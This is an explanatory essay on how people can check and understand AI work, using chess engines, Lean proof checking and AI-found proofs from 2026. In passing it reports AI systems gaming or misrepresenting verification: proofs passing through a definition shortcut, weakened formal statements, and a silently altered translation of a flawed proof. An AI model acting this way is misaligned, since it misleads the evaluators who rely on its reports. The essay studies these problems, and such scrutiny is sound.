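Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, used Stockfish 16, a modern engine, to grade more than 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021. They followed each year's top 20 players overall, top 20 under 20 and top 20 over 65. The moves of the overall top 20 improved from the mid-to-late 1990s, as engines became strong enough to be useful to them, until the early 2010s, but without a sudden rise like the one in Go. The juniors improved abruptly around 1999. They had gained access to strong engines and the internet at about the same time, so engines may explain only part of the improvement. The over-65s also improved abruptly, in the mid-2010s, but the study has few of their moves from the early years, so that jump may only reflect a more reliable sample.

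The top players' accuracy correlated strongly with the strength of the best available engine (*r* = 0.75). This is weak evidence that engines caused the improvement, because any two things that rise over the same decades will correlate.

The top 20 players overall showed no visible improvement from the neural-network engines that followed AlphaZero in the late 2010s. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero's influence had made him "a very different player". His moves in 2018 and 2019 were among his best but did not quite match his peak of 2012 and 2013. By the late 2010s, chess players had been training with superhuman engines for more than a decade, whereas Go players first got one in 2017. The chess and Go studies also measured different parts of the game. Bilalić and colleagues left out the first ten moves of chess games, while the gains in Go were largest in the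 opening.

In *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run*, Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) analysed more than 1.6 million moves from 1890 to 2014 and found that play had improved, according to a press release on the science news site Scimex. Players also came to perform well at younger ages. This change was associated with players' generation rather than with events that affected all ages at once. The researchers suggest that digital training may have given younger generations more experience, but they do not isolate its effect.

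The two studies differ on the size of the recent gains. Between 1995 and 2010, the share of moves that matched the engine's choice rose by more than 8% in Strittmatter and colleagues' data, but Bilalić and colleagues found an improvement of only about 2%. Bilalić and colleagues point out that the earlier study covered only world champions and their opponents, which may explain the difference.

Engines improved much faster than people. The top human rating rose by 152 points in 28 years, from Garry Kasparov's 2720 in 1985 to Magnus Carlsen's 2872 in 2013. The best publicly available engine gained 160 points in four years, from 2712 in 2002 to 2872 in 2006, and Stockfish 16 is now rated above 3550. Engine ratings come from a separate list, so the comparison is rough, but Bilalić and colleagues estimate that Carlsen would have to play about 1,000 games against Stockfish to have a chance of winning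 one. The strong form of the fixed-evaluator assumption, that people don't improve, is therefore false in chess, but the weak form, that AI improves faster, has been true for decades.

### Teams of people and engines

For a while, engines were roughly as strong as people, and people could still add something to their play. In 1998 Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both could consult an engine, a format Kasparov called advanced chess. The player proposed plans, the engine checked them for blunders, and the player made the final decision. The match ended 3–3.

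Later freestyle chess tournaments allowed any combination of people and computers. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* counts eight large events between 2005 and 2008. Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, two American amateurs, won the first against a field that included grandmasters. The pair were better at using engines than at playing chess. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, compared the same players across ordinary tournaments, human–engine team tournaments and engine-only tournaments. They concluded that engines make people's traditional competitive skills obsolete.

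The clearest evidence that a person could add strength also dates from 2005. Arno Nickel, a German grandmaster of correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, won two games and drew one against the supercomputer Hydra, the strongest chess machine of its time. Nickel's rating in ordinary chess never rose above 2128, far below a grandmaster's level.

At tournament speeds, this advantage probably disappeared between 2008 and 2017. In 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others doubted that human–engine teams still had much of an edge over engines alone. In a large freestyle tournament in 2017, an engine playing by itself came first and the best team came third. That same year, Kasparov still believed that a team with the right operator could beat the best machines. The estimate is rough because tournament results also depend on hardware, preparation and luck. A proper test would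 have the same engine play many games with and without a human partner, with the same hardware and time limits.

In correspondence chess, people may have contributed for longer. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* argues that players still do original research into openings with their engines, though ChessBase was promoting a database of correspondence games at the time. Not much of a human contribution is visible in the results anymore. In the 32nd World Correspondence Championship, which allowed engines, 119 of the 136 games were draws. The correspondence chess blog 200 Open Games (2023) counts only three genuine wins, after excluding the losses of a player who withdrew and a resignation in a level position. Two of the three came from one-move blunders, including one where a player gave away a knight for nothing, which no strong engine would have suggested.

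If the engines on both sides play well enough to draw, a person could improve many moves without changing any results, so the large number of draws does not prove that the human partners contributed nothing. But when people did change a result, they mostly did so by making a mistake.

A chess player can improve and still stop being useful to an engine. Overruling the engine helps only if it corrects more errors than it introduces, and the same is true for an evaluator deciding whether to trust an AI's answers. Suppose an engine chooses the wrong move in 10% of difficult positions. Its human partner corrects 40% of these errors but also replaces 3% of the good moves with bad ones. Years later, the engine is wrong only 2% of the time, and the partner, who has also improved, corrects half of the errors and spoils only 2% of the good moves. These invented figures give the following results for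 1,000 difficult positions.

| | Engine's errors | Errors repaired | Good moves spoiled | Net effect of the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 100 | 40 | 27 | +13 |
| Later | 20 | 10 | 20 | −10 |

The person has improved on both counts but now makes the team worse. To help again, she would have to spoil fewer than about 1% of the good moves while still repairing half of the errors, and this standard rises each time the engine improves. In chess she can accept every move the engine suggests, because it is designed to win, which is also her goal, and the rules settle who has won. An evaluator cannot do the same, because checking an AI's output may be her only way to find out whether its aims match hers.

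## Trusting proofs that a computer has checked

In mathematics, an evaluator can verify an AI's proof without reading all of it or taking it on trust, by running it through a program that checks every step by fixed rules. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof or why.

Mathematicians had reasons to want such a program before AI began writing proofs. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) point out that papers in some fields now routinely exceed a hundred pages, and referees often check only the most important papers line by line. For the rest, mathematicians rely on what Klowden and Tao call "smell", a trained sense of whether an argument is sound. This works fairly well on human writing, because people with poor intuition tend to make other visible mistakes. AI-written proofs can look flawless and still contain elementary errors, so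 a good smell is now weaker evidence that a proof is correct.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a proof as an object that has to fit its statement. A proof of "p and q" is a pair, made of a proof of p followed by a proof of q. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small example, adapted from the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*, is the claim that "p and q" implies "q and p":

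```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun ⟨a, b⟩ => ⟨b, a⟩
```

The first line is the statement, where ∧ means "and" and → means "implies". The second line is the proof, a function that takes a pair ⟨a, b⟩ and returns ⟨b, a⟩. Lean's kernel, which does the final check, compares the two lines. The input is a proof of "p and q", so a proves p and b proves q. The output must prove "q and p", so its first entry must prove q and its second must prove p. They do, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the author had forgotten to swap the entries, the first would prove p instead of q, and the kernel would reject the proof.

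A research proof contains far more steps, but the kernel checks them all in the same way, whether a person or an AI wrote them. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. A mathematician who relies on the result has to trust the kernel but not the AI.

### What a person still has to check

A proof can pass the check and still rest on something nobody has proved. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains that Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so that people can carry on and fill the gap later. Lean also accepts any axiom an author adds without proof, so someone could declare the theorem itself an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Both problems are easy to detect, because a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on and reveals any remaining "sorry". *ProofVMM*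 (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026), a scheme for grading Lean proofs, allows only Lean's three standard axioms.

The kernel itself could be faulty. Lean has already had one soundness bug, the kind that can let a false proof through, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. The kernel is deliberately small so that people can inspect it. Users can also export a proof and check it with a different program, as Lean's creator, de Moura, points out in *Lean* (2026). A false theorem would then have to get past both programs.

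The statement is the hardest part to check, because Lean has no record of what its author meant. Xena's example is an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The attempt covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and people will discover the mistake when nobody can prove the statement.

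A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. Mickus and Petkevičius use the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, which holds for all a, b ≥ 0. Suppose an AI states it in Lean only for a, b ≥ 1. This weaker version is true and its proof passes, but it does not cover a = ¼ and b = ½. The definitions behind a statement can hide similar problems. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a 2026 project in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks without any real proof because of a shortcut in a definition.

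People therefore have to read the final statement and the definitions it uses, but they can skip the rest. Some of a proof's thousands of intermediate results may be oddly worded or useless, but this does no harm because the kernel has checked that the whole chain leads to the final statement. In an appendix to *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields* (2026), Ken Ono and Jujian Zhang of the company Axiom Math describe a system that separates the two parts, writing the statement in one file and the proof in another. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs and wrote the Lean code, and the author read the main text and checked the main Lean definitions and statements.

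The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, but it can still be long because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of human-checked mathematics, lacks many of the definitions that current research needs. A recent attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, according to Xena.

AI can help compare a formal statement with the original, though not yet reliably. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash approved as faithful were too weak. GPT-6 Sol never approved a weakened statement but recognised only 52.4% of the faithful ones. Mickus and Petkevičius also examined ten linked projects on fast multiplication. The projects' website listed five as proved, but two of those had proved only special cases of the claim.

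### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of a famous conjecture that hardly anyone had read. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity *u* and pressure *p* of a fluid change over time:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = *ν*Δ*u* − ∇*p* + *f*, with ∇ · *u* = 0

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. On the right, viscosity (*ν*) evens out differences in velocity, differences in pressure push the fluid along, and *f* is any external force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a motion that starts smooth always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time.

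Clay's official description gives four versions of the problem, and proving any one of them counts as a solution. In versions A and B, motion with no external force stays smooth forever, either in unbounded space (A) or in a repeating pattern (B). In versions C and D, a smooth start and a smooth force can lead to a breakdown in the same two settings.

OpenAI proved C and D in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth external force sets it moving. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches, and its speed grows without limit while the fluid's total energy stays finite. This settles the problem as Clay posed it, but not whether a fluid can break down without an external force. Someone who read only that the equations "blow up" could easily miss that this question is still open.

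The work began on 1 September, after OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of Clay's problems. They gave A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. The researchers used an AI tool to pass useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. The written proof is 166 pages, and the Lean version has about 616,000 lines.

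The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that nobody outside OpenAI had seen the proof when the company first told reporters about the result. After OpenAI published the text and the Lean code, TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) noted that outside mathematicians had yet to review the paper. Scientific American still wrote that the Lean check "all but guarantees its correctness". Writing that about an unreviewed 166-page proof would have been reckless without such a check.

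The outside reader's most urgent task was therefore to compare the Lean statement with Clay's description. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls this the crucial step that people still have to do. An important detail to check was how smooth the force had to be. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed a way to produce singularities by combining infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow, but the force they needed was not smooth enough for the prize. OpenAI's proof relied heavily on their work. If the Lean statement had allowed a rougher force, it would have described a result much closer to theirs, and the kernel would still have accepted its proof.

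The theorem was new, and so was the speed of the Lean work. The mathematical consultant John D. Cook recalls an estimate from 2005 that translating one page of an undergraduate textbook into checkable form took 40 hours. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, he assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long, which gives 132,800 hours of human work for 166 pages. OpenAI's figure of 17 hours is elapsed time, however many copies of the model were running, so the comparison is not quite fair. Even so, a check that would once have taken a large team years now takes less than a day.

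### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems, and the next day it withdrew three of them over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn papers did not. A wrong sign is easy to overlook in a long calculation, but Lean's kernel rejects any step that depends on it.

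Lean code in the same folder as a paper does not always certify the paper's main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Its notes describe the results as being at different stages of verification, with Lean versions of about 42% of the main ones, according to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). Xena expects the remaining code to pass inspection, but in mid-November nobody had inspected it systematically. Comparing hundreds of Lean statements with the papers had become a bottleneck, even though it is less work for people than checking the proofs.

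### When the prose and the Lean code differ

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, object that Lean code can give false confidence in the written proof beside it. They distinguish two tasks that are both often called autoformalisation. In one, the theorem's statement is already correct in Lean, and an AI uses the written proof as a guide to find a proof that the kernel accepts. In the other, the AI must translate the whole text faithfully, including every definition and step of the argument.

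An AI can produce a valid formal proof without faithfully translating the text it was given. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true statement and asked for the same argument in Lean. The statement was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the correct value is 1. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. A reader who saw only that the Lean version passed might have concluded that the original argument was right.

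Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in OpenAI's paper limits the size of a function's first *m* derivatives, using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean result needs *m* + 5, which makes it weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, by a different method. They do not say that either passage in the paper is wrong.

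These differences weaken the case for the paper's written proof but not for the theorem. If the paper's lemma turned out to be false, the written proof would have a gap, but the Lean proof uses the weaker lemma instead, and the kernel has checked that this is enough for the rest of the proof. Bastounis and colleagues accept this, writing that the Lean code shows "the theorem is correct". Their objection matters most to people who want to learn from the paper or reuse its lemmas, since they would be relying on steps that perhaps nobody has checked.

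When the purpose is to translate a whole text, mistranslation can affect the theorems too. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into 45,000 Lean declarations. Members of the Lean community soon found serious faults. For one book, Meta reported that 56% of the target statements were done, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. The kernel had checked the proofs, but they proved the wrong statements. Meta had left most of the checking for faithfulness to other AIs.

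Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is impossible to automate in general. Suppose a textbook defines a number as the smallest *n* for which a certain equation has no solution. If there is no such *n*, the definition is meaningless and the translator should stop. They show that no program can recognise every such case. Lean may hide the problem, because it defines the smallest element of an empty set of natural numbers as 0. However, the result is about programs that must handle every possible text, so it does not prevent a mathematician from checking one particular statement.

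### Whether trusting Lean means trusting an authority

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that mathematicians come to know something by trying to refute it until they have convinced themselves. Lean does part of this work, because it rejects a proof until it has no gaps, but the person who reads the result has not gone through the process. Friedman therefore thinks he does not know that OpenAI's theorems are true until he has studied them.

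Lean differs from most authorities because people can test it. Anyone who doubts OpenAI can download the code, list the axioms and run the check again, with another program if they distrust the kernel. They do not have to consider the company's reputation or motives. Mathematicians also routinely use published theorems whose proofs they have not read, trusting referees who may not have checked every line either.

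In practice, though, not everyone can repeat the check. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the Xena post's author to examine it. His or her own machine ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only on a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which Anthropic provided. Most people will have to trust the few who can run such checks and read the statements, but they will be trusting several independent people who all examined the same code.

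Friedman is right that the check does not make anyone understand the proof. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge's work on the Euler equations had prompted the rumour that OpenAI heard, and they had a Lean-verified proof by 22 August 2026. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", according to Quanta Magazine.

### Errors in the classification of finite simple groups

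Mechanical checking can also show people where to look for mistakes. In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations that you can combine and reverse, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and a theorem known as the classification lists every finite simple group. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling some 15,000 pages. They announced the proof in 1983 but did not close a known gap until 2004, in a 1,221-page paper, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu.

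In October 2026 the staff of Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to write the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the result has 43.1 million lines. During this work, the team found a flaw in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important part of the classification. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues avoided the flaw by using a different argument in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true.

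Huxiu traces the flaw to a 1986 paper by Walter and reports 34 substantive errors in all. The paper made a general claim that fails for a group called PSL₂(49), and specialists had not corrected the claim in 40 years. Once they had the counterexample, they could check the claim for a single group with 58,800 elements, which is far easier than searching thousands of pages. Axiom then worked with two experts on the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, to prove a new result that fills the gap. In this case the check both certified a theorem and improved people's ability to evaluate the published literature.

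The formal statement has had less scrutiny. It depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of all 26 exceptional groups called sporadic groups. That is less than one line in every 7,000 of the whole project, but Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's agents proved it. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But the proof would not expose a definition that is too broad, because adding groups that do not belong would weaken the theorem and leave it provable.

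Mathematicians can now look for errors in their own work in the same way. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model. Going too fast carries some danger, since a bad definition in a shared library affects everything people build on it. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, warn that a careless attempt to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

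### Software with security proofs

People can also state formally what a program should do, for example that it never reads memory outside its own area, or that unpacking a compressed file always returns the original. According to de Moura, a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean early in 2026 and proved the new code correct for every possible input.

Anthropic has since applied the idea more widely. Its October 2026 post *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs before a proof was possible. By comparison, human experts spent 20 person-years on proofs for a single operating-system kernel, seL4.

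Such proofs could help evaluators with the problem that Wen and colleagues found, where raters approved faulty programs that had passed all their tests. A proof covers every input included in its statement, not just the ones someone thought to test. The evaluator still has to read the statement to see what it covers. One of Anthropic's proofs, for a library for RISC-V processors, rules out crashes from memory errors only in single-threaded test programs and only for inputs up to a certain size, so it doesn't show that the library is secure in every respect.

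### Work that has no formal statement

People can also check work other than mathematics and code in this way. Cook suggests proving that a company's security rules do not contradict one another, or that a contract written as software cannot create liability above a certain amount. In each case, someone first has to state the aim precisely, and a poorly chosen statement can make the proof irrelevant.

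Nobody knows how to write such a statement for much of what people ask AI to do. Examples include whether a summary leaves out something important, whether a medical plan suits a patient, whether a research question is worth the effort, and whether an AI is being honest about its reasons. A proof also can't establish factual claims about the world, because it shows only what follows from its assumptions. Even the Navier–Stokes theorem is about equations that treat a fluid as continuous. Real water consists of molecules, and no Lean proof can establish how closely the equations describe it.

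## Understanding proofs that AI has found

Mathematicians can now rely on theorems whose proofs nobody has read, but it is less clear that they learn anything from them. In 1994 the geometer and Fields medalist William Thurston wrote that mathematicians are "not trying to meet some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". He thought their work succeeds when it helps people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly. By that standard, an AI that proves a thousand theorems has achieved something only if people understand more afterwards.

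*Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (Srivastava, 2026) uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how much mathematicians can miss if they learn only that a proof is valid. The proof that people found in the 1990s mattered to number theorists mainly because it showed the power of modularity, a body of ideas that now organises much of their subject. If a machine had produced a valid but opaque proof in 1990, mathematicians would have learned that the theorem was true, but they would still have had to discover everything that made the real proof important.

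Understanding a proof also makes a person better at evaluating an AI's other work. Someone who knows why a theorem needs an assumption can notice when an AI applies the theorem where that assumption fails, even if the work has no formal proof.

### Tao's five stages

Terence Tao, a Fields Medallist at UCLA, took up Thurston's view in a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. In the essay based on the lecture, *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), he starts from the goal of solving as many problems as possible and revises it whenever someone could meet it without helping mathematics. Counting solutions rewards wrong ones, so people have to verify them. But nobody may understand a verified proof, and even a clear explanation achieves little if other mathematicians never use it. Tao ends up with five stages:

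1. Someone finds a proof.
2. People or programs verify it.
3. The authors explain it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use it in their own work.
5. The field works it into its textbook theory, in its natural generality and with the best available proof.

AI has made finding and verifying proofs much faster. Explaining them is harder to automate, because no program can check whether an explanation is clear. Tao finds that AI-written proofs often give trivial steps too much space and the new idea too little, and leave out how the result relates to earlier work. Digestion takes longer still, because it depends on volunteer referees and on other mathematicians choosing to learn the result, which the authors and their tools cannot do for them. Turning the result into textbook theory is slowest, because a whole field has to agree on the right definitions and proof. Tao considers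 this stage the most valuable. Many applications become possible only after it, and AI models themselves learned mathematics from theories people had refined in this way.

Tao expects AI to get better at explaining, but he warns that an explanation can be too smooth. When people write up a proof, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows readers where the difficulty lies. When he was much younger, Tao struggled through a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain and covered a page with frustrated notes. He learned how Bourgain thought from such struggles. A polished AI text may present the easy and hard steps in the same tone, which makes it pleasant to read but hard to learn from.

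Tao predicts that if AI keeps improving, a backlog will form at every stage. Proofs will pile up faster than people can verify them, verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up, readable papers faster than referees can handle them, and published results faster than the field can absorb them. The backlog had already begun when he wrote the essay in August 2026. A website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems held dozens of AI-generated proofs. For a substantial number of them, no expert had volunteered to check the argument, and several submitters had said they were not qualified to check it themselves.

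People's understanding can increase even as the backlog of proofs grows. Suppose a field produces 100 proofs a year and its members have time to digest 50. AI then raises the output to 1,000, and better explanations allow people to digest 200. They now understand four times as many new proofs each year, but the share they understand has fallen from a half to a fifth. If AI didn't help people digest proofs, they would still understand 50 a year, and the share would fall to a twentieth. Tao's prediction is therefore compatible with rising, constant or even falling understanding. The outcome depends on what happens to a proof after someone has verified it, and this differed considerably among three results from 2026.

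### The Euler equations

On 15 August 2026 Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's models, proved that solutions of the Euler equations for a frictionless fluid can break down. They checked the proof in Lean, but the models' English explanation was barely readable, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. The two mathematicians then went through the proof step by step and began rewriting it so that other researchers could follow it.

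Buckmaster came to understand the proof well enough to explain its main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) reports that Tao called this "a refreshing change" from communicating through AI. Half an hour is enough for one expert to explain a proof's strategy to another, but not to go through every step.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent about a year developing an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked out by hand, so they knew the plan of the proof before the AI filled in the details. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in November they announced a stronger result on the Navier–Stokes equations than OpenAI's. Extending an argument is a sign of understanding it, but the pair had been working with AI all along, so the new result does not show how much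 of the extension came from their own understanding of the first result.

### The unit distance conjecture

Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2*n*. More elaborate arrangements do somewhat better, but the conjecture was that none gives more than *n*^(1+o(1)) pairs, where o(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, which means that for some fixed number δ above zero, the best arrangement has more than *n*^(1+δ) pairs for arbitrarily large *n*.

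Outside mathematicians wrote a follow-up paper to the disproof. Noga Alon, a leading combinatorialist who had heard Erdős lecture on the problem, wrote that the construction uses fairly sophisticated tools from algebraic number theory "in an elegant and clever way". OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery* uses this comment to promote the company's models, so it was selected to be favourable. Still, Alon could hardly have judged the construction elegant without following how it works.

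The result was probably easier to understand because it was a disproof. The model had to describe one family of arrangements and count its pairs, and experts could examine that family with tools they already knew. A proof of the conjecture would have had to cover every possible arrangement.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function adds up the reciprocals of the whole numbers, each raised to a power *s*:

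ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Leonhard Euler showed that the zeta function, ζ(*s*), can be written as a product with one factor for each prime number, so its behaviour carries information about the primes. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that ζ(*s*) is zero only where the real part of *s* is ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If it is true, a known formula estimates the number of primes up to *x* with an error not much larger than √*x*.

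On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions. He published it only as Lean code, about 17 million lines, which Williams says is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the proof within a day. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), endorsed by the organisations that develop Lean and its library, expresses "full confidence" in it. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, because it was part of Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted it. Two of the checkers have formal proofs that, given set theory, they cannot accept a false proof.

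Alpöge had not yet mastered much of the mathematics himself. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the written proof is about 60,000 pages long. Alpöge first said it was more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke. Reading 60,000 pages at ten pages a day would take more than 16 years. "I figured I can't produce anything readable anyway," Alpöge wrote, adding that most of the proof is probably unnecessary.

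*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that on the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of another proof, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. People could read Masullo's proof, unlike Alpöge's, but they had more reason to doubt it.

### Two weeks of explaining the Riemann proof

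Mathematicians immediately began writing a readable account. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein posted a guide the day after the release, written with the help of three AI models, and extended it a day later. Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, produced two far shorter editions of the Lean proof, one compact and one more readable. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the compact edition proves the same statements and passed every check. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) builds on all of this work to give a short derivation.

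*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated guide, outlines the proof, which uses a sum over primes minus its expected value. The hard part is an estimate showing that this adjusted sum stays below *x* raised to a power just above ½ throughout certain long stretches of numbers. If ζ had a zero with a real part greater than ½, the adjusted sum would exceed this limit somewhere in those stretches, so there is no such zero. Zeros also come in mirror-image pairs across the line where the real part is ½, so there are none on the other side either.

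A reader can follow this outline without having any idea why the estimate holds. The argument for it uses chains of about √*x* theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another, together with several other advanced theories. The readable accounts don't explain the argument in any more detail than this.

| Version | Released in 2026 | Length | Proves the hard estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
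| Alpöge's Lean proof | 20 November | about 17 million lines | Yes |
| Rubinstein's guide, second version | 22 November | 265 pages | No, reduces it to 13 unproved hypotheses |
| Sernau's Lean proof, readable edition | 25 November | about 300,000 lines | Yes |
| Sernau's Lean proof, compact edition | 25 November | about 76,000 lines | Yes |
| Holtz's derivation | 2 December | a short paper | No, leaves one arithmetic bound unproved |

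So by early December, people had explained how the rest of the proof follows from the estimate, but the only complete proof of the estimate was in Lean. Many mathematicians were interested, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes a talk on 1 December for which hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

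Mathematicians have had only two weeks with the Riemann proof, so it would be unfair to conclude that it is beyond people when the Euler proof was not. The two proofs also require different background knowledge. For the Euler proof, Buckmaster and Alpöge were specialists working through a plan they had helped to develop. The Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio (cited by Torres), and few people know all of it.

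### Certainty without comprehension

Gamburd, a mathematician at the City University of New York, thinks something fundamental changed with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026. He contrasts certification, which makes a statement certain, with demonstration, which shows someone why it is true. For three centuries, with a handful of disputed exceptions, mathematicians certified statements by demonstrating them, so they did not need to distinguish the two.

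Gamburd thinks earlier computer proofs do not count against this view. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, a computer checked nearly two thousand configurations, but people had devised the strategy and could explain it. In the Navier–Stokes proof, AI agents also assembled the strategy, and as far as Gamburd knew, nobody had read the whole proof. He expects AI to produce proofs that nobody could read in a lifetime, because training rewards a model when the proof checker accepts its work but gives it no reason to prefer a readable proof.

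Gamburd compares mathematicians' everyday trust in theorems they have not checked to holding a promissory note, because anyone with the training can ask to see the proof. If no human can follow the proof, nobody can redeem the note, and believing the theorem becomes an act of faith in whoever certified it. Gamburd therefore argues that the danger begins when journals publish such results and other mathematicians build on them.

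Alpöge's first version of the Riemann proof comes close to the unreadable proof that Gamburd predicted. Within five days, however, Sernau's team had cut it to less than half a percent of its length. The compact edition is about an eighth as long as the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof. Much of the first version's difficulty evidently came from how Alpöge and Claude had written it, so its length is a poor measure of how hard the theorem is to understand. But the shorter Lean file still only certifies that the proof is correct, and Gamburd's worry applies to it until someone can explain the estimate.

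### Whether an unread proof adds anything

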